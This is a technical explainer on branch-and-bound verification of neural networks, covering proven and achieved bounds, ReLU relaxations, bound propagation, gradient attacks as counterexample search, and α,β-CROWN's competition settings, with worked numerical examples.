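# Attacks and simulated trajectories as achieved bounds in branch-and-bound verification of neural networks

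## The verification problem and the two bounds on its worst case

Neural network verification aims to prove that a neural network, or a physical system controlled by one, meets a requirement for every input in an allowed range. For example, an image classifier might have to keep its label when every pixel changes slightly, or a controller might have to keep an aircraft out of a forbidden region from every starting state. Testing alone cannot establish this. In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out that the input space is effectively infinite, so nobody can check every point, and that good results on a large sample may not carry over to new inputs.

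A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, turns the requirement into a single number that is positive exactly when the requirement holds, and looks for the worst case, the lowest value this number can take. An argument that covers all inputs at once gives a lower bound on the worst case. Trying a single input gives an upper bound, because the worst case is at least as bad as the result for any one input. Attacks on classifiers and simulations of controlled systems produce upper bounds, which verifiers use to find failures and to guide the proof.

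A team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign develops α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), a verifier that recurs throughout this literature. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) places it first among the thirteen tools it lists for the field's yearly competition.

### Networks, allowed inputs and the margin

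A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

A neuron is one of these units, and its pre-activation z is its input. When z is positive, the neuron is in its active phase and outputs z. When z is negative, it is in its inactive phase and outputs zero. At z = 0, both phases give the same output.

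An input's activation pattern is the list of phases of all neurons at that input. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, so the network reduces to one linear function plus a constant. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) shows that the inputs sharing a pattern form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, and that the gradient of the network is the same everywhere inside it. A ReLU network is therefore a continuous function made of linear pieces. Finding the lowest point on one piece is easy, but n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

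The allowed inputs form a set X. In robustness problems, X is usually a ball around one example x₀, the set of all inputs within distance ε of x₀. If distance is the largest change in any coordinate, the ball is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. X can also be a polytope, a bounded region defined by linear inequalities. In control problems, X is typically a box of initial states.

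The margin f(x) is the number that must stay positive. If class i is the right label and y₁, y₂, … are the classifier's scores, then

f(x) = min over j ≠ i of (yᵢ(x) − yⱼ(x)),

which is positive exactly when class i beats every rival. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show that this reduction works for any requirement built from linear inequalities on the output with "and" and "or". For a single inequality c·y > b they append a final layer that computes c·y − b. An "or" becomes a maximum of several such terms and an "and" becomes a minimum, and both fit into extra layers of the network. Margins in control can take in more than the network. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial, write the drop in an energy-like quantity V from one time step to the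 next as a single function of the state, with the controller and the physical dynamics inside it.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) counts a margin of exactly zero as passing, while Li and colleagues require a strictly positive margin. The examples below use the strict requirement.

### Floor, minimum, ceiling

Let f* be the true minimum of f over X. A proven bound (or dual bound) is a number that f* is mathematically guaranteed not to fall below. An achieved value (or primal bound) is f(x′) for one actual input x′ in X. The minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any member of the set, so

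proven bound ≤ f* ≤ achieved value.

The gap is the difference between the proven bound and the lowest achieved value found so far. An achieved value takes one run of the network, and as Bunel and colleagues note, any heuristic can choose the input. A proven bound takes far more computation because it has to account for every input in X.

Three situations can arise:

- The proven bound is positive. Then f* is positive too, and the property is verified.
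- Some achieved value is zero or negative. The property is falsified, and the input that attains the value is a counterexample.
- The proven bound is zero or negative while every achieved value is positive. Neither conclusion follows, and the verifier must tighten its bounds or answer "unknown".

A negative proven bound may only mean that the bound is loose, but it is easy to misread as a sign of failure. Liu and colleagues describe the same problem for methods that enclose all possible outputs in a larger set, because that set can extend outside the safe region even when every real output is safe.

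The competition's specification files describe a counterexample, so "unsat" (no input satisfies the description) means verified and "sat" means falsified. According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero, the same as running out of time. A tool that cannot decide therefore usually scores better by returning "unknown" than by guessing.

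A verifier is sound if it never answers "verified" when a counterexample exists, and complete if it always reaches a decision given enough time. A verifier that relies on a single proven bound is sound but not complete.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take one input x between −1 and 1, three ReLU neurons, and the margin

f(x) = −0.2 − 0.8x + 2ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(x − 0.5).

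The term −0.8x bypasses the three neurons. A strictly layered network can reproduce it with a fourth neuron, ReLU(x + 1), because −0.8x = 0.8 − 0.8ReLU(x + 1) on [−1, 1]. That neuron's input is never negative on this interval, so it adds no difficulty.

The three neurons switch on at x = −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Between those points f is a straight line, with slopes −0.8, 1.2, −0.8 and 1.2 from left to right. Its lowest point must lie at a kink or at an end of the interval:

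| x | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

For instance, f(−0.5) = −0.2 + 0.4 + 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.2, and f(0.5) = −0.2 − 0.4 + 2 − 1 + 0 = 0.4. These are the two local minima, so the true minimum f* is 0.2 and the property holds. An attack that descends from x = 0.7 stops at x = 0.5 and returns 0.4, which is a valid achieved value but higher than f*.

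Enumerating the pieces works here because there are only four. For a network with thousands of neurons, a verifier needs a bound it can compute without checking each piece separately.

### Relaxing a ReLU

The standard device is a relaxation, which replaces each neuron by simple linear limits that contain its true behaviour. Suppose the verifier has shown that a neuron's pre-activation z always lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always active, and if u ≤ 0 it is always inactive. In both cases the neuron is stable, its output is exactly linear, and there is nothing to relax. If l < 0 < u the verifier must treat the neuron as unstable, and three lines then enclose the graph of the ReLU in a triangle:

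ReLU(z) ≥ 0,  ReLU(z) ≥ z,  ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). Fast methods keep only one line below, ReLU(z) ≥ αz, for some slope α between 0 and 1. Any such α gives a valid lower bound, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The verifier can therefore tune α to look for a better bound without invalidating the proof, and the α in α,β-CROWN refers to this tuning.

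In the example all three neurons are unstable:

| Neuron | Range of z | Weight in f | Line that bounds f from below |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x + 0.5) | −0.5 to 1.5 | +2 | ReLU ≥ α₁(x + 0.5) |
| ReLU(x) | −1 to 1 | −2 | ReLU ≤ 0.5(x + 1) |
| ReLU(x − 0.5) | −1.5 to 0.5 | +2 | ReLU ≥ α₃(x − 0.5) |

The sign of a neuron's weight determines which line the verifier uses. A neuron with a positive weight can reduce f only by being small, so the verifier uses its lower line. The middle neuron has a negative weight and reduces f by being large, so the verifier uses its upper line.

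### Bound propagation

Bound propagation carries such lines through the whole network to obtain one linear function that lies below f. Li and colleagues describe the backward version that α,β-CROWN uses, which works from the output towards the input. At a ReLU layer, it replaces each neuron by its lower or upper line according to the sign of the neuron's current coefficient. At a linear layer, it multiplies the coefficients by the weight matrix, which adds no error. The result at the input is a bound f(x) ≥ a·x + b for all x in X. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to compute, because it occurs where each coordinate with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and each coordinate with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit. The whole pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a graphics processor can run many passes at once.

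With one hidden layer the pass is short. Substituting the three lines gives

f(x) ≥ −0.2 − 0.8x + 2α₁(x + 0.5) − (x + 1) + 2α₃(x − 0.5)
   = (−1.2 + α₁ − α₃) + (2α₁ + 2α₃ − 1.8)x.

Over [−1, 1] a line b + ax has its minimum at b − |a|, so the proven bound is

−1.2 + α₁ − α₃ − |2α₁ + 2α₃ − 1.8|.

Raising α₁ or α₃ changes the slope equally, but raising α₁ increases the constant while raising α₃ decreases it, so α₃ should be 0. Setting α₁ = 0.9 then makes the slope zero, which gives f(x) ≥ −1.2 + 0.9 = −0.3 everywhere. Since −0.3 is not positive, the root problem (the whole interval, before any splitting) remains undecided, although the property is true.

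Cruder methods give looser bounds on the same network. Interval arithmetic, which adds up the worst case of each term separately, gives −1.0 + 0 − 2 + 0 = −3.0. Reluplex, an early verifier, capped each unstable ReLU at the constant u, whereas later tools use the slanted line, and its relaxation gives −1.8. Fast-Lin, Neurify and related methods make the lower line parallel to the upper one, which sets α₁ = 0.75 and α₃ = 0.25 and gives −0.9. Rounding α₁ up to 1 and α₃ down to 0 gives −0.4.

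The value −0.3 is the best a verifier can obtain if it relaxes each ReLU separately. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) stresses that the triangle is optimal for a single neuron as a function of its own pre-activation, but not for the network as a whole. A relaxation that treated all three neurons of the example together could reach 0.2. The same group spent more than 22 CPU-years computing the optimal neuron-by-neuron bound for networks trained on two standard image sets, to measure the largest radius within which no input can change the label. Attacks succeeded at radii consistently 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the relaxation could certify, and using the optimal relaxation hardly narrowed the gap. Part of such a gap may come from attacks that miss closer counterexamples, but on the smaller networks, where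 an exact solver could find the true radius, the relaxation still fell well short of it.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents one way past that barrier, a tighter relaxation that still handles one neuron at a time. It is tighter because it treats the several inputs that feed the neuron together with the ReLU. It doesn't help in the example, because each neuron there has a single input.

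In deeper networks, the limits l and u for a neuron in a later layer are also proven bounds, which the verifier computes by running the same procedure with that neuron as the output. Loose limits widen the triangles, which loosens the bounds in later layers. Xu and colleagues found that tuning the α values tightens these intermediate limits as well as the final bound. Bound propagation can therefore give tighter bounds than a linear-programming solver, which optimises over the triangles exactly but keeps the limits fixed.

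When the goal is to find a maximum, such as the upper edge of a reachable set (the set of all states a system can be in at a given time), the roles swap. A sampled value is then a lower bound on the maximum, and the proven bound is an upper bound. In the example, the opposite choice of lines gives f(x) ≤ 1.8 + (1.2 − 2α₂)x, where α₂ is the slope of the middle neuron's lower line, and setting α₂ = 0.6 gives an upper bound of 1.8. The sample x = 0 gives a lower bound of 0.8, and the true maximum is 1.0, at x = 1. Sherlock, a tool by Dutta and colleagues, closes this kind of gap by raising the lower bound. It climbs to a local maximum, uses an exact solver to check whether any input exceeds that value by more than a chosen tolerance, and repeats until none does.

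### Branch and bound

When the root bound is undecided, a complete verifier splits the problem into smaller ones and bounds each separately. This is branch and bound, a technique from the 1960s. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several verifiers of quite different ancestry were special cases of it. The loop runs as follows:

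1. Start a list of open sub-problems containing only the original one.
2. Take a sub-problem off the list and split it into parts that together cover it.
3. Compute a proven bound for each part, and evaluate f at one or more inputs. The lowest achieved value so far is the incumbent.
4. Discard every part whose proven bound is positive. Return the others to the list.
5. Stop with "verified" when the list is empty, with "falsified" when the incumbent is zero or negative, and with "unknown" when time runs out.

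If the goal is to find the exact minimum rather than a yes or no, step 4 discards any part whose proven bound exceeds the incumbent, and the loop stops when the gap is small enough. Bunel and colleagues turn this into the yes-or-no version by starting the incumbent at 0. The bound for the whole problem is the lowest bound among the parts, so the proof is sound as long as each part's bound is sound.

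Verifiers split a problem in two ways. An input split cuts X along one coordinate. A neuron split considers one unstable neuron in two cases, active and inactive. Input splits suit problems with few inputs, including many control problems. They are impractical for images, which have thousands of coordinates, so verifiers split neurons instead.

In the example, splitting on the sign of x is both at once, because x is the pre-activation of the middle neuron. For x in [−1, 0] the middle and last neurons are inactive. Only the first is unstable, so

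f(x) ≥ −0.2 − 0.8x + 2α(x + 0.5) = (−0.2 + α) + (2α − 0.8)x,

and α = 0.4 removes the slope and leaves a bound of 0.2. For x in [0, 1] the first two neurons are active. Their terms add up to 2x + 1 − 2x = 1, so

f(x) ≥ 0.8 − 0.8x + 2α(x − 0.5) = (0.8 − α) + (2α − 0.8)x,

and α = 0.4 now gives 0.4. Both bounds are positive, the list is empty, and the property is verified. The two bounds also equal the true minima of the two halves, a piece of luck that larger networks seldom grant.

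The choice of split matters even at this size. The table gives the proven bound on each side when the verifier splits on one neuron and narrows the range of x to match:

| Neuron split | Cut at | Inactive side | Active side |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x + 0.5) | x = −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.067 |
| ReLU(x) | x = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| ReLU(x − 0.5) | x = 0.5 | −0.133 | 0.4 |

Two of the choices finish the proof in one step, while the third leaves [−1, 0.5] open and requires another round. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) links the method's scalability to the rule that picks the next neuron.

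Narrowing x was easy because each neuron in the example takes x directly as input. Deep in a network, "this neuron is active" is a condition on the input that no box can express, and plain bound propagation fixes the neuron's phase but drops the condition. This can stall the search. Suppose the first neuron is inactive (x ≤ −0.5), the middle one active (x ≥ 0) and the last inactive. No input satisfies all three conditions, but with those phases the formula becomes −0.2 − 2.8x, whose minimum over the full interval [−1, 1] is −3.0. The verifier has no neuron left to split and no positive bound. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with this kind of bounding is incomplete for this reason, and restored completeness by using a linear-programming solver to check whether such fully split cases contain any input.

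A later method, β-CROWN, includes the forgotten conditions in the calculation. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes it as attaching to each split a multiplier β ≥ 0, which the verifier tunes along with α. In the impossible case above, x + 0.5 ≤ 0, so adding β(x + 0.5) can only lower the expression, and −0.2 − 2.8x + β(x + 0.5) is still a valid lower bound. With β = 2.8 the x terms cancel and the bound is −0.2 + 1.4 = 1.2, so the verifier can remove the empty case from the list without a separate check.

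Branch and bound trades the tightness of each bound against the number of bounds computed. On one set of image-classification problems, Xu and colleagues compared their verifier with an earlier one that solved a linear program for every part. Theirs needed 2,589 branches on average, compared with 585 for the earlier one, but finished in about 12 seconds rather than 523.

### The violated version

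Subtracting 0.25 from the margin gives g(x) = f(x) − 0.25, for which the property fails. Its local minima are −0.05 at x = −0.5 and 0.15 at x = 0.5. In bound propagation, subtracting a constant from the output lowers each bound by that constant, so the root bound falls from −0.3 to −0.55, and the two halves have bounds of −0.05 and 0.15.

The right half is verified because its lower bound, 0.15, is positive. The left half is still open. Its lower bound, −0.05, is the true minimum, but a verifier cannot tell from the bound alone whether the property is false or the bound is loose. Evaluating g(−0.5) = −0.45 + 0.4 = −0.05 falsifies the property. Further splitting would also falsify it. Cutting at x = −0.5 leaves no unstable neuron on [−1, −0.5], so g(x) = −0.45 − 0.8x exactly on that interval, and the line reaches its minimum at the real input x = −0.5.

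Finding an input with a non-positive margin at the root would have made all the splitting unnecessary. Such inputs run from x = −0.5625 to about x = −0.458, roughly 5% of the allowed interval, so a single random guess would probably miss them.

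## How attacks and simulations find achieved values

A random guess finds a counterexample to g, the failing version of the example, about one time in twenty. An attack improves on guessing by using the gradient, the list of rates at which the margin changes with each input coordinate. One backward pass through the layers computes the whole gradient, with computation comparable to running the network, however many coordinates the input has.

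### Projected gradient descent

The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at an allowed input and repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − η · sign(∇f(xₜ))).

Here ∇f(xₜ) is the gradient at the current point, η is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside X to the nearest point inside it. When X is a box, taking the sign of each gradient entry moves every coordinate by the full step, even where the gradient is small. Projection then moves any coordinate that has passed its limit back to that limit. *Less is more* gives the same kind of update as an ascent on a loss function, and notes that image pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. The attack keeps the lowest margin it finds, which may not be the last one.

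At x = 0.8 in the example, all three neurons are active, so the slope is −0.8 + 2 − 2 + 2 = 1.2 and the update moves left. At x = −0.8, all three are inactive, so the slope is −0.8 and the update moves right. Both runs in the table start with a step of 0.25, an eighth of the interval's length, and halve it each time so that they settle quickly.

| Step size | x, starting at 0.8 | f(x) | x, starting at −0.8 | f(x) |
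|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.8 | 0.76 | −0.8 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.55 | 0.24 |
| 0.125 | 0.425 | 0.46 | −0.425 | 0.29 |
| 0.0625 | 0.4875 | 0.41 | −0.4875 | 0.215 |
| 0.031 | 0.519 | 0.423 | −0.519 | 0.215 |
| 0.016 | 0.503 | 0.404 | −0.503 | 0.203 |

The first run approaches x = 0.5, where the margin is 0.4, and the second approaches x = −0.5, where the margin is at its true minimum of 0.2. The margin rises on both sides of x = 0.5, so the first run gives no sign that a lower value exists elsewhere. For g, every value in the table is 0.25 lower. The run from −0.8 then reaches a margin of −0.01 on its first step, at x = −0.55, and the verifier can stop with a counterexample. The run from 0.8 never gets below 0.15.

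Projection has no effect in these runs because the slopes at both ends of the interval point inwards. If the allowed inputs ranged only from 0.6 to 1, the first step from 0.8 would land at 0.55, and projection would move it back to 0.6. The margin at 0.6 is 0.52, the minimum over that smaller set.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one long step instead of many short ones, which requires less computation but is cruder. At x = 0.1 the slope is −0.8, so FGSM steps right to lower the margin, but the step ends at x = 1 and raises the margin from 0.72 to 1.0. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes a stronger attack in the verifier CORA, based on the sets CORA computes for its proofs. This attack falsified 60.3% more instances than FGSM did.

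### Starting points and targets

In the example, every start below 0 leads to x = −0.5 and every start above 0 leads to x = 0.5. A random start therefore has an even chance of finding the true minimum, and the chance that ten random starts all miss it is about one in a thousand. This is why attacks use restarts, which repeat the whole descent from different points. Restarts can run in parallel on a graphics processor.

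Starting points that differ as inputs can still produce nearly the same network outputs. For one CIFAR-10 classifier (ten classes of small images) trained to resist attacks, *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) reports that the outputs at uniformly random starting points were only 0.38 apart on average. Descents from such points may well end in the same place. The paper's remedy, output-diversified sampling, raised the average distance to 6.41.

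The method draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each of the network's K outputs. With w as the list of weights and y(x) as the outputs, *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) writes the resulting direction as

d = ∇(w·y(x)) / ‖∇(w·y(x))‖.

Moving along d pushes the outputs in a random direction, raising some class scores and lowering others. The attack takes one or more of these steps, using only the signs of d when X is a box, and then begins its ordinary descent on f. Each initial step takes about as much computation as one PGD step, and each restart draws new weights. The method is useful only when the network has several outputs. With a single output, as in the example, scaling d to length one removes the size of the weight, so d can only point up or down the slope.

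PGD on a classifier's margin can also miss a counterexample, because the margin is the smallest of several differences and its gradient follows only the closest rival class. Suppose the correct class leads one rival by 0.5 − 0.3x and another by 0.9 + x, for x between −1 and 1. At x = 0 the first rival is closer, so PGD increases x and stops at x = 1 with a margin of 0.2. If the attack targets the second rival instead, it decreases x to −1, where that rival's score is 0.1 higher than the correct class's.

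Multi-targeted PGD therefore runs one attack for each wrong class, or nine for a ten-class problem and 199 for a 200-class one. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) treats these runs as another way to diversify outputs and notes that both methods depend on restarts. It favours a single search along the conjugate gradient, which combines the current gradient with earlier search directions, and argues that this diversifies outputs without the extra computation of restarting.

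### Sampling without gradients

Some tools treat the network as a black box that they can run but not differentiate. The simplest method evaluates f at random points and keeps the lowest value. For g, a sample of 32 random points misses every counterexample 18% of the time.

A Sobol sequence removes much of that luck by placing each new point in a gap left by the earlier ones. Scaled to the interval [−1, 1], the sequence begins −1, 0, 0.5, −0.5, and the fourth point happens to minimise f. Even without this coincidence, at least one of the first 32 points must fall in the violating interval, wherever it lies, because the points are 0.0625 apart and the interval is about 0.104 wide.

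The advantage shrinks as the number of input coordinates grows. If the counterexamples filled a box 5% as wide as X in each of five coordinates, they would make up one part in 3.2 million of the allowed inputs. With ten coordinates, they would make up about one part in ten trillion. Sampling tools therefore follow a broad search with a local one.

SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, illustrates the full sequence. According to Ladner and colleagues, it reads the input limits from the specification, evaluates a set of Sobol points, and stops if one of them is a counterexample. Otherwise it picks regions around the highest and lowest outputs, assuming that violations are most likely near these extremes. It searches these regions with particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of points moves towards the best positions found so far, and with L-BFGS-B, a local method that respects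 input limits and uses estimates of slope and curvature. Finally, it searches around each optimum with Sign-OPT, an attack that only needs to know whether a trial input violates the requirement. SobolBox also reports "unsat" based on its samples, without proving that no counterexample exists.

NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, first runs a "simulation-guided" search for counterexamples over a fixed number of samples. If it finds none, it uses reachability analysis, which encloses all possible outputs. For larger networks, it also has a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that works from sampled runs and gives only probabilistic guarantees.

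In control problems, each evaluation is a simulation. The tool picks an initial state, runs the controller and the physical system forward, and records the smallest margin along the trajectory. If the tool can also compute gradients through the time steps, PGD can search over initial states as it does over images.

### When an achieved value counts

All of these methods give valid achieved values, as long as the input lies in X and the value is the true margin there. A poor search only leaves a larger gap.

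Rounding complicates both conditions, since computers store numbers to limited precision. In earlier years the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem, because one tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample just outside the allowed inputs, and the judges could in principle accept both results.

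The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers then run the network on it in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running neural networks. If the result misses the condition for a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise another tool for answering "unsat".

### The order of work in α,β-CROWN

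The tutorial by Li and colleagues describes three stages for typical control problems. In the first, PGD minimises the margin from a large batch of starting points. If PGD finds no counterexample, the second stage is an attempt to verify the whole problem with a single bound-propagation pass.

If the bound is inconclusive, the third stage, branch and bound, starts from the limits on each neuron computed in that pass. The tutorial's version splits the input box and attacks the subproblems as it goes, because counterexamples may be easier to find in smaller regions.

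The first two stages can settle many problems on their own. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal competition entrant, runs only PGD and then two forms of bound propagation, and returns "unknown" if neither decides. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the documentation for its MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN, gives a small example. The verifier used 100 PGD restarts, one of the basic bounding methods and no branch and bound on 20 images of handwritten digits, where each pixel could change by up to 0.01. It verified 4, falsified 13 and left 3 undecided.

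Li and colleagues note that users can change the order of attacks and verifiers to suit the problem. CORA computes bounds for each set first and attacks only if the bounds are inconclusive. Agate, another 2026 entrant, ran its attack and its branch and bound in parallel.

Suppose the attack takes time a and settles a share p of the problems, while the first bounding stage takes time b and settles a share q. Attacking first takes a + (1 − p)b on average, and bounding first takes b + (1 − q)a. The attack should therefore go first when p/a is greater than q/b, that is, when it settles more problems per second.

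Attacks are often the better way to find counterexamples for large image classifiers, because bounding these networks takes a lot of computation. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) ran α,β-CROWN on four sets of image problems, with networks of 14.4 million to 31.6 million parameters. The initial PGD attack found counterexamples for all the instances known to be violated, before branch and bound began. Some of the instances that stayed undecided may also have counterexamples.

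### Published settings and the ACAS Xu exception

By default, α,β-CROWN's attack runs before the other stages. It uses 64 random restarts of 100 steps each, or 6,400 gradient computations per attack if no restart succeeds early. MathWorks gives the initial step size as one eighth of each coordinate's range, as in the example, and the decay factor as 0.99. After 100 steps, the step size is still 37% of its initial value, so the attack explores for much longer than the runs in the table that halve the step size. Users can also switch on output-diversified starts, or a variant called GAMA that adds a temporary term to the objective to steer the early steps.

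ACAS Xu, a long-standing benchmark, has different settings. It consists of 45 small networks that give aircraft steering advice to avoid collisions, each with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* reproduces the configuration that α,β-CROWN's developers published:

| Setting | Default | ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Attack order | before | after |
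| Random restarts | 64 | 10,000 |
| Separate first bounding stage | on | off |
| Time before stronger bounding starts | in effect never | 20 seconds |
| Time before PGD starts during input splitting | in effect never | 80 seconds |

MathWorks prints the defaults for the last two settings, the "patience" values, as 108 seconds, almost certainly a misprint for 10⁸ seconds (about three years). With the ACAS Xu values, the verifier begins by splitting the input box along its longest side and bounding each part with a fast method. After 20 seconds it switches to tuned bounds and a more selective rule for choosing which side to split. If the problem is still unresolved after 80 seconds, it starts the attack.

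MathWorks names the possible attack orders but does not define them. "After" most naturally means after the first proven bounds, which here must come from input splitting because the separate bounding stage is off.

Neither the developers' file nor the MathWorks page explains this order, but the benchmark suggests a reason. In the 2024 competition, α,β-CROWN verified 139 ACAS Xu instances and falsified 47, according to figures in *Out of the Shadows*. An attack cannot succeed on a property that holds, so it would have been wasted on about three instances in four. Each attack would also take a lot of compute, since 10,000 restarts of 100 steps make a million gradient computations. Bounding takes much less, because the networks are small, there are only five inputs to split, and the verifier handles 1,000 parts at a time.

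The late attack is then a last resort. In 2026 the competition allowed six hours for the benchmark's 186 instances, an average of 116 seconds each, so an attack that starts after 80 seconds has about half a minute left. Starting late does not in itself lose points, because the competition gives no bonus for speed.

Other benchmarks have their own values. A configuration file that the user zhouxingshi published for a power-grid benchmark sets 100 restarts.

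### Why attacks miss counterexamples

MathWorks warns in its documentation that failing to find an adversarial example "does not mean that none exist". An attack can miss one by getting stuck in a local minimum, as the run from 0.8 did. More restarts help only if at least one begins where the slope leads to a counterexample, and a deep network can have an enormous number of local minima.

Gradients can also be useless as a guide. Consider the margin

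h(x) = 0.3 − 8ReLU(x − 0.95)

on [−1, 1]. It stays at 0.3 until x = 0.95 and then drops to −0.1 at x = 1. Below 0.95 the neuron is inactive and the gradient is exactly zero, so PGD does not move. Only a start in the last 2.5% of the interval leads to a counterexample, and 64 random restarts all miss that stretch about one time in five. Researchers call this masking when the gradient hides a weakness that is really there. Some networks mask gradients everywhere: the competition's traffic-sign classifiers use the sign function, which is flat except where it jumps, so its true gradient gives an attack no direction at all.

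The proven bound can help in such cases. Applying the upper line of the ReLU triangle to h gives h(x) ≥ 0.1 − 0.2x, which is lowest at x = 1. Evaluating h there gives −0.1, a counterexample that PGD would probably need many restarts to find. This works only if the bound has a slope. In the three-neuron example, the tuned bound was −0.3 at every input, so it gave no reason to try one input over another.

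The attack may also miss counterexamples because they occupy too small a region. It can step over that region, as a step of 0.25 can cross the violating interval of g, which is less than half as wide as the step. Smaller steps reduce this risk but cover less distance, and when there are many inputs, even a large number of starts may include none near a counterexample.

In practice, strong attacks can miss counterexamples that exist. In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang collected image problems that no verifier could prove and that had survived both PGD with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps and AutoAttack, a standard combination of several methods. A search that used branch and bound to direct the attack found counterexamples for some of them.

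## What an achieved value changes inside branch and bound

The effect of an achieved value depends on the verifier's task. A verifier that only has to decide whether the margin stays positive (the yes-or-no task) discards a subproblem once its proven bound exceeds 0, while one that has to find the minimum margin (the optimisation task) discards it once the bound exceeds the incumbent.

A better attack can shorten the optimisation task by reducing the value that each lower bound has to exceed. In the yes-or-no task, an achieved value matters only if it is zero or negative, in which case the search stops with a counterexample.

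### Discarding against the incumbent

In the optimisation task, a subproblem is worth keeping only if it might contain a margin below the best one found so far, the incumbent. Bunel and colleagues store each open subproblem together with its proven bound. When a new achieved value lowers the incumbent, their algorithm removes every subproblem whose stored bound is now too high, without recomputing any bounds.

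In the three-neuron example, cutting at x = 0 gives a proven bound of 0.2 for the left half and 0.4 for the right half. The table shows the state of the search after that cut for three different incumbents:

| Incumbent | Input that attains it | Left half (bound 0.2) | Right half (bound 0.4) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | x = 0.8, a starting point before any descent | open | open | 0.56 |
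| 0.4 | x = 0.5, the higher local minimum | open | tied | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | x = −0.5, the true minimum | tied | discarded | 0 |

*Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019) also discards a subproblem whose bound ties the incumbent, since it cannot improve on the incumbent. This ends the search if the incumbent is 0.2. If the incumbent is 0.4, the left half stays open, and the verifier has to find the better value there, either with another attack or by splitting again at x = −0.5, which leaves two exactly linear pieces.

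Real attacks rarely land exactly on a minimum. The PGD runs in the previous section ended at 0.404 and 0.203. With an incumbent of 0.203, the verifier cannot discard the left half, whose lower bound is 0.2. The algorithm still stops if the user has set a tolerance of, for example, 0.01, because the gap is only 0.003.

A short calculation shows how much the quality of the attack matters. Let m be the true minimum over one subproblem, and let e be the amount by which its proven bound falls short of m. Let the incumbent be f* + δ, where δ is the amount by which the attack misses the true minimum. The optimisation task discards the subproblem when

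m − e > f* + δ, which is the same as e < m − f* − δ.

An attack that misses the optimum by 0.1 therefore does as much harm as loosening every proven bound by 0.1. Once δ is zero, only tighter bounds or better splits can shrink the tree.

### Discarding against zero

For the yes-or-no task, the corresponding condition is e < m, which is easier to meet. Suppose the first cut in the example is at x = −0.5, which gives bounds of 0.2 for [−1, −0.5] and 0.067 for [−0.5, 1]. Both are positive, so the property is verified. The optimisation task needs another cut, because 0.067 is below the true minimum of 0.2 and even a perfect incumbent cannot prune the larger piece. Cutting that piece at x = 0, for instance, gives bounds of 0.2 and 0.4 on the two new pieces.

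The optimisation task takes more work, but it gives the size of the margin as well as its sign. Bunel and colleagues point out that verification doesn't need the exact minimum, though a positive minimum measures how far the property is from being violated.

Their yes-or-no version starts the incumbent at 0, a target that no input need attain. This target also allows a different form of bounding, in which the verifier adds the condition "the output is at most 0" to the relaxed problem and checks whether any point satisfies all the constraints. If none does, no counterexample can exist in that subproblem, and the verifier discards it without computing how far above 0 its margin stays.

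### Why attacks do not shrink the tree when the property holds

If the property holds, every achieved value is positive, however strong the attack. None can replace the starting incumbent of 0, so the test for discarding a subproblem never changes.

Suppose also that the bounding method and the branching rule use only the subproblem itself and its proven bounds. Then a run with attacks and a run without them build the same tree, by induction from the root. Whenever a subproblem appears in both trees, both runs compute the same bound for it, and either both discard it or both split it into the same children.

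The verifier has to deal with every subproblem in that tree, in whatever order, before it can answer "verified", so attacks on a true property only add time. In the example, the yes-or-no search consists of the whole interval and its two halves, whether the best achieved value is 0.76, 0.4 or 0.2.

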